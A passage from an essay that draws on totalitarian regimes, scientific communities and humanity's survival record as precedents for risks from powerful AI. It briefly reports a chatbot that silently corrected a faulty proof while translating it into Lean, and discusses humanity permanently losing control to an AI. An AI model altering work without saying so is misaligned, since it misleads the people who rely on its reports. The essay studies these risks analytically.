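Foreign armies ended two of the four regimes. A coalition led by the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain defeated Nazi Germany in 1945, after twelve years of Nazi rule. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital within weeks. Both regimes had attacked their neighbours, and neither was invaded for humanitarian reasons. They might have survived longer if they had killed only their own citizens.

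Stalin's rule ended with his death in 1953. His successors greatly reduced the killing but kept the one-party state and the planned economy, which lasted until 1991. In China, the Communist Party abandoned the Great Leap while Mao was still in power, but only after tens of millions of people had died, by most estimates. Mao reasserted his power through the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his opponents that began in 1966. After he died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives and moved the economy towards markets, but the party stayed in power and still governs.

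The victims in these cases never overthrew the people who were killing them. They had to wait until a stronger army defeated the regime or its elderly ruler died.

### Caplan on succession

In highlights of his chapter, published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or through bad luck. If totalitarianism is inherently unstable, it is not a lasting danger to the world, but if these regimes were merely unlucky, future ones could learn from their mistakes.

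He thinks the main weakness was succession. A regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last, but a state with free and prosperous rivals can't keep its future leaders ignorant of those rivals without falling dangerously far behind them. The successors learn how much better people live elsewhere and lose their commitment.

In a later commentary, Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan added an argument about selection. Revolutions bring bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers to power. Once the regime is stable, it attracts cautious careerists instead, and within two generations they vastly outnumber the believers. Caplan (2010) wrote of Mikhail Gorbachev's generation that "as tyrants go, they were wimps". In his view, Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, was one of these careerists. By the time Gorbachev realised how dangerous his reforms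 were, he could have kept power only through mass murder, and Caplan thinks he was too squeamish for that.

China's history partly supports him. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* also attributes the different choices of the Chinese and Soviet governments to a difference in generation. The elderly men who crushed the Chinese protests of 1989 belonged to the revolutionary generation, whereas Gorbachev was born long after the Russian Revolution. But one of those elderly men was Deng, who had ended Maoism. A successor can evidently have milder goals than the founder and still be willing to shoot people to keep the party in power.

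North Korea is a harder case for Caplan. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948, longer than the Communists ruled the Soviet Union, and has passed power to an heir twice. The regime has survived even though South Korea, a rich and free rival with the same language, is just across the border. One of Caplan's readers suggested that a ruling family can choose and train heirs for brutality. Another replied that a ruthless father may well have a mild son, and Caplan thinks that inheritance selects less strongly for bloodthirstiness than a struggle for power does.

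### A regime without rivals

Caplan's greatest fear is a totalitarian government of the whole world. It would face no foreign armies, and its future leaders would have no freer country to compare with their own. Ilya Somin argues much the same on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, and adds that nobody could emigrate. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists technologies that might also help such a regime last, including better surveillance, reliable lie detectors and longer lives for dictators. Lie detectors would let a regime promote only sincere believers, which would weaken the process that produced Gorbachev.

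In an extract on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent probability, which he admitted involved guesswork, that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers, considers the risk much lower because most long-lasting regimes would not last forever. Caplan's estimate doesn't require the regime to last forever, so the two estimates are only partly comparable.

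A commenter on Caplan's highlights reasonably objected that dictators usually justify their extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have. Caplan could answer that a regime can find enemies at home, as Mao did with the rightists. Rivals also may not have to be free, at least to stop conquest. Germany lost most of its soldiers to Stalin's army, and the Vietnam that removed Pol Pot was a one-party state to which Rummel attributed well over a million murders. Free countries mattered more for the slow loss of faith that Caplan describes.

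### The state or its ruler

A pessimist could say that this history gives the fear of AI a precedent in fact as well as in fiction, because powerful agents with bad goals have already escaped control and killed tens of millions of people. An optimist could reply that even the worst of them failed to kill everyone, and that most either fell or became much less murderous within a few decades.

Both describe the record correctly, but the hopeful reading depends on what stopped these states. Caplan's argument suggests that it was mainly the existence of other states and the mortality of dictators, and not all powerful agents face these limits. It is also unclear, according to the philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, whether Hitler and Stalin aimed to rule the entire world or had the means to build lasting regimes. If they never tried to take over the world, the fact that they didn't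 is little evidence that such an attempt would fail.

This is evidence about collective agents only if the states had goals of their own. Killing fell sharply after Stalin died, even though the same party, police force and ministries remained, which suggests that much of it had been his doing. Mao's refusal to admit that his policies had failed also made a great difference.

Other evidence suggests that the design of the state mattered as well as the man in charge. According to a Hoover Institution article, the Soviet command economy was notably resistant to change from 1930 to 1985, under leaders with very different temperaments, who reshuffled its ministries and left the rest alone. The Great Leap also repeated a Soviet disaster under a different ruler. In both countries the state had taken control of farming, and almost all the dead came from the countryside, where the food was grown.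 The two cases aren't independent, since China had copied much of its system from the Soviet Union. The inflated harvest reports are stronger evidence, because Mao did not order his officials to deceive him. The organisation, rather than one man's plan, caused the famine that followed.

The Soviet state may have had a lasting goal of its own, to keep the party in power, while its readiness to kill millions to remake society came largely from Stalin. Only the Soviet Union and China allow even a limited test of which goals belonged to the state and which to its leader, because their regimes outlived Stalin and Mao. The Nazi government collapsed within days of Hitler's suicide, and Pol Pot outlived his regime, so nobody knows how either state would have behaved under a successor.

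## How science corrects fallible people

Scientific communities are barely group agents, but they have discovered far more than any of their members could have alone, even though those members are about as vain and careless as other people. A scientist can build a career on showing that a famous colleague is wrong, whereas Mao dismissed his defence minister for telling him that the Great Leap Forward was failing. Scientific communities are therefore the most encouraging of the three kinds of institution, provided their ways of catching mistakes work.

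### Results that nobody can check alone

In 2015 the two largest teams at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The paper had 5,154 authors, and 24 of its 33 pages listed their names and institutions. Some had built the detectors, while others had calibrated them, written the software that picks out rare collisions, or worked on the statistics. None could have checked all of that work personally. In Polymath, the online mathematics project, by contrast, one good mathematician could read the finished proof from beginning to end.

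In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had all the evidence for its result. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to anyone in it. He did not settle on either, but suggested that the second might be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that knowing something requires having the evidence for it. Either way, a physicist who uses a colleague's calibration doesn't have the colleague's reasons for believing it, but she has good reason to think that the colleague has them.

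In a later paper, Hardwig argued that this requires the colleague to be honest, competent and careful, and to know where her own competence ends. Her teammates can rarely test any of this directly, so they rely on her reputation. Hardwig thought that trust was often more basic to science than data or logic, because most researchers can get the data only by trusting someone. This reliance on trust also means that one careless specialist can spoil a result that thousands of people depend on.

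### Norms, credit and review

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought made scientific knowledge reliable:

- Communism, which later writers often call communalism: discoveries belong to everybody, so scientists should publish them.
- Universalism: scientists should judge a claim without regard to the nationality, religion or rank of the person making it.
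- Disinterestedness: they should not let personal gain distort their results.
- Organised scepticism: they should suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, and no claim is exempt.

Merton believed that fraud was virtually absent from science, though he did not think scientists were unusually virtuous. His explanation was that they have to show their work to rivals who can test it.

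Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. Even a selfish scientist therefore has a reason to share her findings, because she can't claim credit for a discovery she keeps secret. She also has a reason to look for mistakes in her rivals' work. But the same reward encourages people to publish too early and to exaggerate their findings.

Most journals and conferences also use peer review, a fairly weak check in which a few specialists read a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review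 process had been rerun. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line.

Replication, in which researchers test the same claim on new data, is a much stronger check, but it can cost as much as the original study and usually brings less credit.

### Spreading out across rival theories

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that the pursuit of credit can improve how a scientific community divides its work. A problem may have one promising approach and one long shot. If every scientist sensibly picks the promising approach and the long shot turns out to be right, nobody will be working on it.

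Suppose that ten chemists want to explain a reaction. Theory A has a 75 percent chance of being right and theory B has a 25 percent chance, and exactly one of them is right. Each chemist working on the right theory has an even chance of finding the explanation, independently of the others. If *a* chemists work on A and *b* on B, the chance that somebody succeeds is:

P = 0.75 × (1 − 0.5^a) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.5^b)

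If the chemists on the successful theory are equally likely to get the credit, the possibilities look like this:

| Chemists on A | Chemists on B | Chance of success | Each A chemist's chance of credit | Each B chemist's chance of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 74.9% | 7.5% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 87.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 93.5% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 96.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.3% | 12.3% | 5.9% |
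| 5 | 5 | 96.9% | 14.5% | 4.8% |

When all ten work on A, a chemist who cares only about credit should move to B, because that raises her chance from 7.5 to 12.5 percent. A second should follow, because her chance would rise from 8.3 to 9.4 percent. A third would not gain by moving, because her chance would fall from 9.3 to 7.3 percent. So the community settles on eight chemists on A and two on B, which is much better than ten and none but not quite as good as six and four.

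Ten chemists who cared only about the answer could agree to split six and four, and would do slightly better than the selfish ones. Credit is useful because it provides most of the benefit of such an agreement without anyone having to make one. However, real scientists have to guess the odds and what everybody else is working on, which Kitcher's model assumes they know. They may also all stay with theory A if that is what the funding agencies pay for.

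Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, found that a community can benefit from communicating less. In his simulations, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one, use whichever looks better, and share their results with some or all of the others. The new treatment is in fact slightly better. If its early results happen to be bad and all the scientists hear about them, they all abandon it and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

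Suppose that each of ten doctors has a 20 percent chance of an unlucky first trial that would make her give up on the better treatment. If they work separately, the chance that all ten give up is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they pool their results, the chance that they are misled falls to perhaps 2 percent, but if they are, all ten will give up. The drawback of working separately is that, on average, two of the ten will go back to the worse treatment until they hear from the others.

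Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right. But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's effect appears only when there are few researchers, small samples and little difference between the treatments. In most of the cases they simulated, more communication did no harm.

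### How often published findings hold up

If Merton's norms keep science reliable, independent researchers should usually be able to confirm what journals publish. The Open Science Collaboration tested this in 2015 by repeating 100 psychology studies. Only 39 percent of the replications matched the original results (The New York Times, 2026), in the replicators' own judgement. By the usual statistical test, 97 percent of the original studies had found an effect, compared with 36 percent of the replications.

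Laboratory biology has had similar trouble. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on 47 biomedical experiments that dozens of laboratories had repeated. Between 15 and 45 percent of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the American military's research agency. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026), researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49 percent of the papers replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Another 40 percent showed no clear effect, and about 10 percent showed a significant effect in a different direction. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

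A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The new study may differ in some way that matters, and Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, so they expected some effects to shrink. Their thirteen measures of success also gave replication rates ranging from 29 to 75 percent. But small samples can't explain much of the failure, because most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. One likely cause is that journals prefer positive findings. In 200 of the papers SCORE sampled, about 90 percent of the reported results were statistically significant.

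SCORE also tested how far scientists follow the norm of sharing. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers. Other researchers could reproduce the published numbers, at least approximately, 91 percent of the time when the authors had shared both data and code, and 38 percent of the time when the data had to be rebuilt from public sources.

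So scientists do not reliably follow Merton's norms. In 2007 Melissa Anderson and colleagues published a survey of 3,247 American scientists, most of whom endorsed the norms but thought their colleagues tended not to follow them. Journals have tightened their rules on sharing data since SCORE's papers appeared, so newer work may hold up better.

Scientists did all this checking and published the embarrassing results. According to the Center for Open Science, experts who tried to predict which claims would replicate were right more than three-quarters of the time. This suggests that specialists already distrust much of what will later fail, so a scientific community's considered opinion may be much more accurate than its journals. But the checking was slow and took a lot of work. SCORE began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and reported its main results in 2026, and it tried to replicate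 only a small fraction of the 3,900 papers it started with.

### Organised fraud

Most of the researchers whose findings failed to replicate were probably honest, but there is now evidence against Merton's claim that fraud hardly exists. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues published a study of paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell places on the list of authors. They estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill papers was doubling every year and a half, while the total number of scientific papers was doubling about every fifteen years.

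The fraud had also spread to journal editors, who are supposed to catch it. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal, who had handled 1.3 percent of its papers but 30 percent of those it later retracted. Some of these editors may have been careless or unlucky, but the pattern suggests that networks of authors and editors were accepting one another's papers.

Part of the increase may be due to more people looking for fraud, and nobody knows how many fakes remain undiscovered. Still, the study undermines Merton's explanation for honesty, which relied on rivals to expose cheats. Researchers have little reason to refute a paper that nobody intends to use. Many universities and hospitals promote people for the number of papers they publish, so a fake can help its author get promoted even if nobody reads it.

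### Lysenko's genetics

Paper mills exploit a scientific community's rewards, but a government can replace those rewards altogether. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, denied that genes existed and claimed that farmers could change the heredity of crops by exposing them to the right conditions. He promised quick improvements in harvests to a government that badly needed them. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed him. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

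In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited it himself. Several of Lysenko's opponents recanted at the meeting, and the authorities then closed genetics laboratories, withdrew textbooks and dismissed large numbers of biologists. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials also followed Lysenko's advice to sow crops very densely, which made the harvests worse.

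Soviet biology still had journals, academies and professors, but a biologist who refuted Lysenko now risked prison instead of earning credit. Lysenko lost power only in the mid-1960s, after the fall of Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected him. Physicists had helped weaken him. In 1964 Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and was therefore hard to punish, spoke against electing one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences.

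Geneticists outside the Soviet Union kept working while Lysenko dominated Soviet biology, and James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA during that period, in 1953. World science survived his rule because no government controlled all of it. A totalitarian world state of the kind Bryan Caplan fears could suppress a branch of knowledge everywhere.

### Many goals instead of one

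Scientific communities suggest that a system can be highly capable without having a single goal. Physics as a whole has no goal, so it can't pursue a bad one as a company or a ministry can. Physicists want different things, and many of them benefit from exposing one another's mistakes. Someone trying to build safe AI might reasonably prefer a system organized this way to a single powerful agent.

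A capability without a goal of its own is available to whoever can pay for it or command it. Physicists gave the American government the atomic bomb, and Lysenko's career shows how quickly a state can impose a goal on a scientific community that had none. Science is therefore a precedent for keeping capability separate from goals, but other institutions have often supplied the goals.

Every check described so far has a more basic limit, because it relies on people who can follow the work. Reviewers must understand a manuscript, rivals must be able to spot a mistake, and replicators must know what to repeat. Scientific results have long been too large for one person to check, but somebody could always check each part.

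### Proofs faster than people can read them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased AI model. They concerned 372 open problems, selected from about 4,000 that the company had given the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Many of the manuscripts are more than 100 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

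Mathematicians could at first examine only a small part of this. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his area. He found seven of them relevant, and a computer had formally verified only one. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

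OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen more. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought that some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

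In mathematics, unlike in most sciences, a computer can verify every step of an argument. Many of the manuscripts came with a proof that can be checked this way, written in the programming language Lean. A Lean proof removes much of the need for the trust that Hardwig described, because it is equally convincing whether or not its author is honest, brilliant or human. At the time of the release, 127 of the 372 solved problems had a Lean proof. Infobae later reported that about 42 percent of the main results had one.

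Even then, people have to check that the computer has verified the right thing. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 when the true value is 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid Lean proof. That proof showed that the theorem is true, but not that the original argument was correct.

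Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one point, the Lean code proves a weaker estimate than the written paper claims and uses a different method. They accept that the code establishes the theorem and don't say that the written proof is wrong. But mathematicians read proofs mainly to learn why something is true and to reuse the ideas, and they can't conclude that the written argument is sound because a machine has verified a different one.

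The release also put pressure on the older norms. OpenAI had not published the model, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the company's claims about how the model worked as unverified until outsiders can do so. Later in October, OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the five wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Caution about an unchecked proof is understandable, but keeping it secret prevents other people who might find a mistake from checking it.

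Human mathematicians may become more secretive as well. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao warned that a mere rumour that somebody was working on a problem could now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which might discourage people from sharing promising ideas (quoted in Willison, 2026). Giving credit to whoever is first has encouraged openness because rivals usually need time to make use of a hint, but it favours secrecy if they need only a few hours.

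### When the reviewers know more than the author

Open-ended research usually has no equivalent of Lean. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credit for experiments. The agents did almost all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, but the researchers rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

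The agents started with sensible ideas much like the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up too soon. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. A similar failure occurs in Zollman's simulations, where an unlucky early result ends the search. A community of separate researchers might have included someone stubborn enough to continue.

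Criticism alone did not help the agents much. They sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and accepted none of their drafts in fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again with a better approach. Organised scepticism corrects a community partly because a researcher who won't change approach can lose out to one who will, and these agents had no such competitor.

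The study was small. The human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a GPT-5.6 model and saw nearly all the same failures, but they did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

The authors could give confident verdicts because they had spent months on the same questions and understood them better than the agents did. Even so, each review took days of an expert's time, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. OpenAI's model needed about three hours for an average result. Where no computer can check the work, people who want to keep up may have to rely on other AI systems as reviewers, and would then need a way to find out whether those reviewers were honest, competent and careful.

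## What humanity's survival so far can show

The strong reading of the precedent argument relies on humanity's track record of living with many powerful institutions without going extinct. Estimating a probability from that record requires deciding what counts as one trial. Depending on that decision, the estimated risk from the next powerful agent ranges from one in five to one in many millions.

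### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate the chance that an unbroken run will continue. If something has happened in all of *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that it won't is 1/(n + 2). The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so even a perfect record never makes the next success certain.

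Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. The rule is meant for people who know only that count. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, quote his warning that the odds would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what governs days and seasons.

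### Three institutions and eighty years

Humanity has survived corporations, states and scientific communities. If each kind of institution is one trial, then *n* is 3, and the chance that the next kind will end humanity is 1/(3 + 2), or 1 in 5.

This record also gives an upper bound on how dangerous new kinds of institution could be. If each kind had a probability *p* of ending humanity, the chance of surviving three would be (1 − p)³. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 63 percent, so 63 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. Surviving three kinds of institution is therefore evidence against the view that nearly every new kind is fatal, but only weak evidence against less extreme views.

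Nuclear-armed states have a longer record and are a better test, because they may have had the means to end humanity. About 80 years have passed since the first atomic bombs. If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives a chance of 1/82, or about 1.2 percent, that these states will end humanity in the next year. The upper bound, found by solving (1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, is 3.7 percent a year.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug has harmed nobody in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/*n* for samples of more than 30. For 80 years, the rule gives 3.75 percent, almost the same as the exact answer.

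If the risk starts at 1.2 percent a year and the estimate falls slightly after every safe year, as Laplace's rule requires, humanity's chance of getting through the next century is 81/181, or 45 percent. This figure depends on the rule's assumption that every possible level of risk was equally likely before the first trial, so it isn't a measurement. Under the same assumption, the first institution in history would have had a 50 percent chance of ending humanity. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this assumption typically makes the rule overestimate the chance of unprecedented events.

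Other starting assumptions are equally reasonable. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one that gives more weight to risks close to 0 or 100 percent. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane allowed for the possibility that the run has no exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes his version, in which the chance of failure is 1/(n + 2)² and shrinks much faster as the record grows.

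| Assumption before the first trial | Risk from the next kind of institution | Risk in the next year from nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace: all levels of risk equally likely | 20% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys: very low and very high risks more likely | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Haldane: an even chance that there is no risk, otherwise as Laplace | 4% | 0.015% |

Laplace's estimate for next year is 82 times Haldane's, although both use the same 80 years. The upper bounds are safer to quote because they don't depend on any of these assumptions.

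### What the nuclear record leaves out

A count of 80 safe years leaves out how close some of them came to disaster. A driver who has never crashed but often falls asleep at the wheel is a worse risk than an alert driver with the same record. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) lists close calls caused by computer malfunctions, power failures, faulty intelligence, a navigation error and a bomber crash, some of which ended safely only because one person stayed calm. It concludes that nobody knows the probability of an accidental nuclear war, except that it isn't zero.

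Avoiding a third world war may also have been luck. Large wars began much less often between 1940 and 2003 than in the decades before, but *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) found a stretch at least as long and as peaceful in most simulated histories where large wars break out at a constant rate. At that rate, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43 percent in any century.

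The number also depends on which event is being estimated. If it is the use of nuclear weapons in war, one of the 80 years was a failure, because two atomic bombs fell on Japan in 1945. The rule then gives 2/82, or 2.4 percent a year. If the event is extinction, some of the 80 years probably shouldn't count, because the few bombs that existed in the late 1940s could not have killed everyone. It is uncertain whether today's arsenals could.

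### Choosing the unit

Even once the event is defined, the estimate depends on how finely the 80 years are divided. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of extinction in the next 80 years if the whole period is a single trial, and almost 1 in 2 if each year is a trial.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, attribute this kind of discrepancy to the starting assumption. Before seeing any evidence, someone who counts in decades gives a decade an even chance of passing safely, while someone who counts in years gives it 1 chance in 11. They propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. After *T* years without the event, the chance of another *t* years without it is 1/(1 + t/T). For the next 80 years this also gives 1 in 2. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula, like Laplace's, does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the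 record is still short.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million firms have existed. None has ended humanity, so the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 100 million that the next one will, with an upper bound of 3 in 100 million. These figures may even be too high for a small firm such as a bakery, but they are almost no evidence of how dangerous a very powerful AI would be.

One problem is that firms are not independent trials. They operate under similar laws, use similar technology and need customers, so whatever stopped one firm from ending humanity probably stopped others too. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with a smaller version of this problem. The researchers pooled three trials in which children received several applications of varnish, and found no harm related to the treatment. They couldn't count every application separately,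 because a child who tolerates the first will probably tolerate the second. They also couldn't measure how closely the outcomes were correlated, because there were no bad outcomes to compare. So they calculated the upper bound on the risk three times, assuming no correlation, a correlation of one half, and a perfect correlation. If the outcomes for 100 million firms were perfectly correlated, the firms would count as a single trial.

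The other problem is that nearly all firms lacked the power to destroy humanity. The fact that a bakery hasn't killed everyone is not evidence that it is safe, because it never could have. The same applies to most of the history of states. Counting 5,000 years of them lowers the estimate to 0.02 percent a year, but no ancient king could have killed everyone on Earth. Even the East India Company, which had a larger army than England's, could have threatened only a part of humanity.

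### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Human observers will always find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the past was. If a nuclear-armed state had ended humanity in 1962, nobody would be alive today to count the years humanity had survived. This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation limit what the observer can see.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the chance of disasters that could have killed them all, because only survivors can examine the record. Their example can be restated with 20 inhabited planets. Each has an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption during some period, and its inhabitants have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving one. On average, ten planets have an eruption, and nine of those lose their inhabitants. That leaves eleven inhabited planets,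 only one of which has had an eruption. Judging by the survivors' records, the risk of an eruption would appear to be 1 in 11, but it was actually 1 in 2.

The distortion is worse for deadlier disasters. If nobody ever survives an eruption, every planet that still has people on it will have no eruption in its records, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on such records. They were writing mainly about natural disasters, but extinction caused by a state would be hidden in the same way. On this view, 80 years of survival are much weaker evidence than they seem.

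Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. Suppose the annual risk from nuclear-armed states is either 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Humanity would survive 80 years about 92 percent of the time at the lower risk, but only about 0.02 percent of the time at the higher. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by more than 4,000 to 1. Any survivors will find that they have survived, whatever the risk was, but there are far more likely to be survivors if the risk is low.

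Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so nobody would object if she took its survival as a sign that the risk was low. A human with the same historical facts has the same relevant knowledge, except that he knows he is the human and not the Martian, and this has no obvious bearing on how dangerous the Earth is.

Thomas thinks the planetary example answers the wrong question. It shows what survivors will probably see if the risk is 1 in 2, but survivors want to infer the risk from what they see. If the record contained few eruptions, they would suspect that the true rate was higher than the recorded one, but their long survival is evidence that the rate is low. He shows that these two effects cancel out over a long record, so the recorded rate is the best estimate.

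Thomas's reply is persuasive, and *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* supports it by arguing that the distortion disappears under both of the main theories of how to treat one's own existence as evidence. *A Pin and a Balloon*, however, maintains that the objections fail. Even if Thomas is right, his reply only lets us take the record at face value, and 80 safe years are still compatible with a risk of 3.7 percent a year.

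### Who survived

Observer selection could hide only disasters that left nobody to describe them. Institutions have destroyed or nearly destroyed particular peoples, but others survived to record those disasters.

In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. It killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants, who had numbered perhaps 15,000. Between 1904 and 1908 the German army and colonial authorities in what is now Namibia killed a large part of the Herero people, by some estimates four-fifths, and about half of the Nama.

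The Congo Free State was at once a state, a business and the personal property of King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled it from 1885 to 1908. His army and the companies to which he granted concessions forced people to collect rubber and ivory, and punished them by killing them, flogging them or cutting off their hands. Estimates of the fall in population range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Nobody had counted the inhabitants beforehand, and disease, famine, flight and a falling birth rate also contributed to the decline, though forced labour made much of this worse. One estimate put the population in 1907 at about 9.1 million. If that is right, the country had lost between about an eighth and about half of its people.

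In the 1970s, the Belgian diplomat Jules Marchal came across the claim of ten million deaths and went to the archives to disprove it. He found a reign of terror he had known nothing about, and published a series of books on it. His work is firmer evidence of how the regime treated people than of exactly how many died.

These cases were included because they went badly, so they can't show how often institutions destroy the peoples they conquer. Most conquered peoples survived, including the Bengalis, despite the famine under the East India Company. No institution has destroyed all of humanity, but few if any could have. The cases do show that institutions sometimes destroyed a particular people when they had the power to do so.

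### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Ćirković and colleagues count two outcomes as existential disasters: the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth, and a permanent and drastic reduction in what it can achieve. People could survive the second, for instance if they permanently lost control of their future to an AI.

Observer selection would not hide a loss of human control, since people would be left to notice it. But they would find it hard to know whether the loss was permanent. Someone living in the Congo in 1900 could see that Leopold was in control but not how long foreign rule would last. Belgium took over the colony in 1908 and ruled it until 1960. No institution has yet taken control of all humanity, so there are no cases to count. Even if one had, a record of a few centuries could not have confirmed that the loss was permanent, and people might not have recognized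 a very gradual loss as an event.

### White swans in Raleigh

A longer record would tighten the upper bounds, but it would not settle whether they apply to AI. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that evidence can't favour one theory over another if both predict it equally well. Martin and colleagues give the example of someone who looks for swans only in Raleigh, North Carolina, and finds that they are all white. This fits the theory that all swans are white, but it fits equally well with the theory that swans are black everywhere except in Raleigh. Finding more white swans in Raleigh won't help to decide between the two theories.

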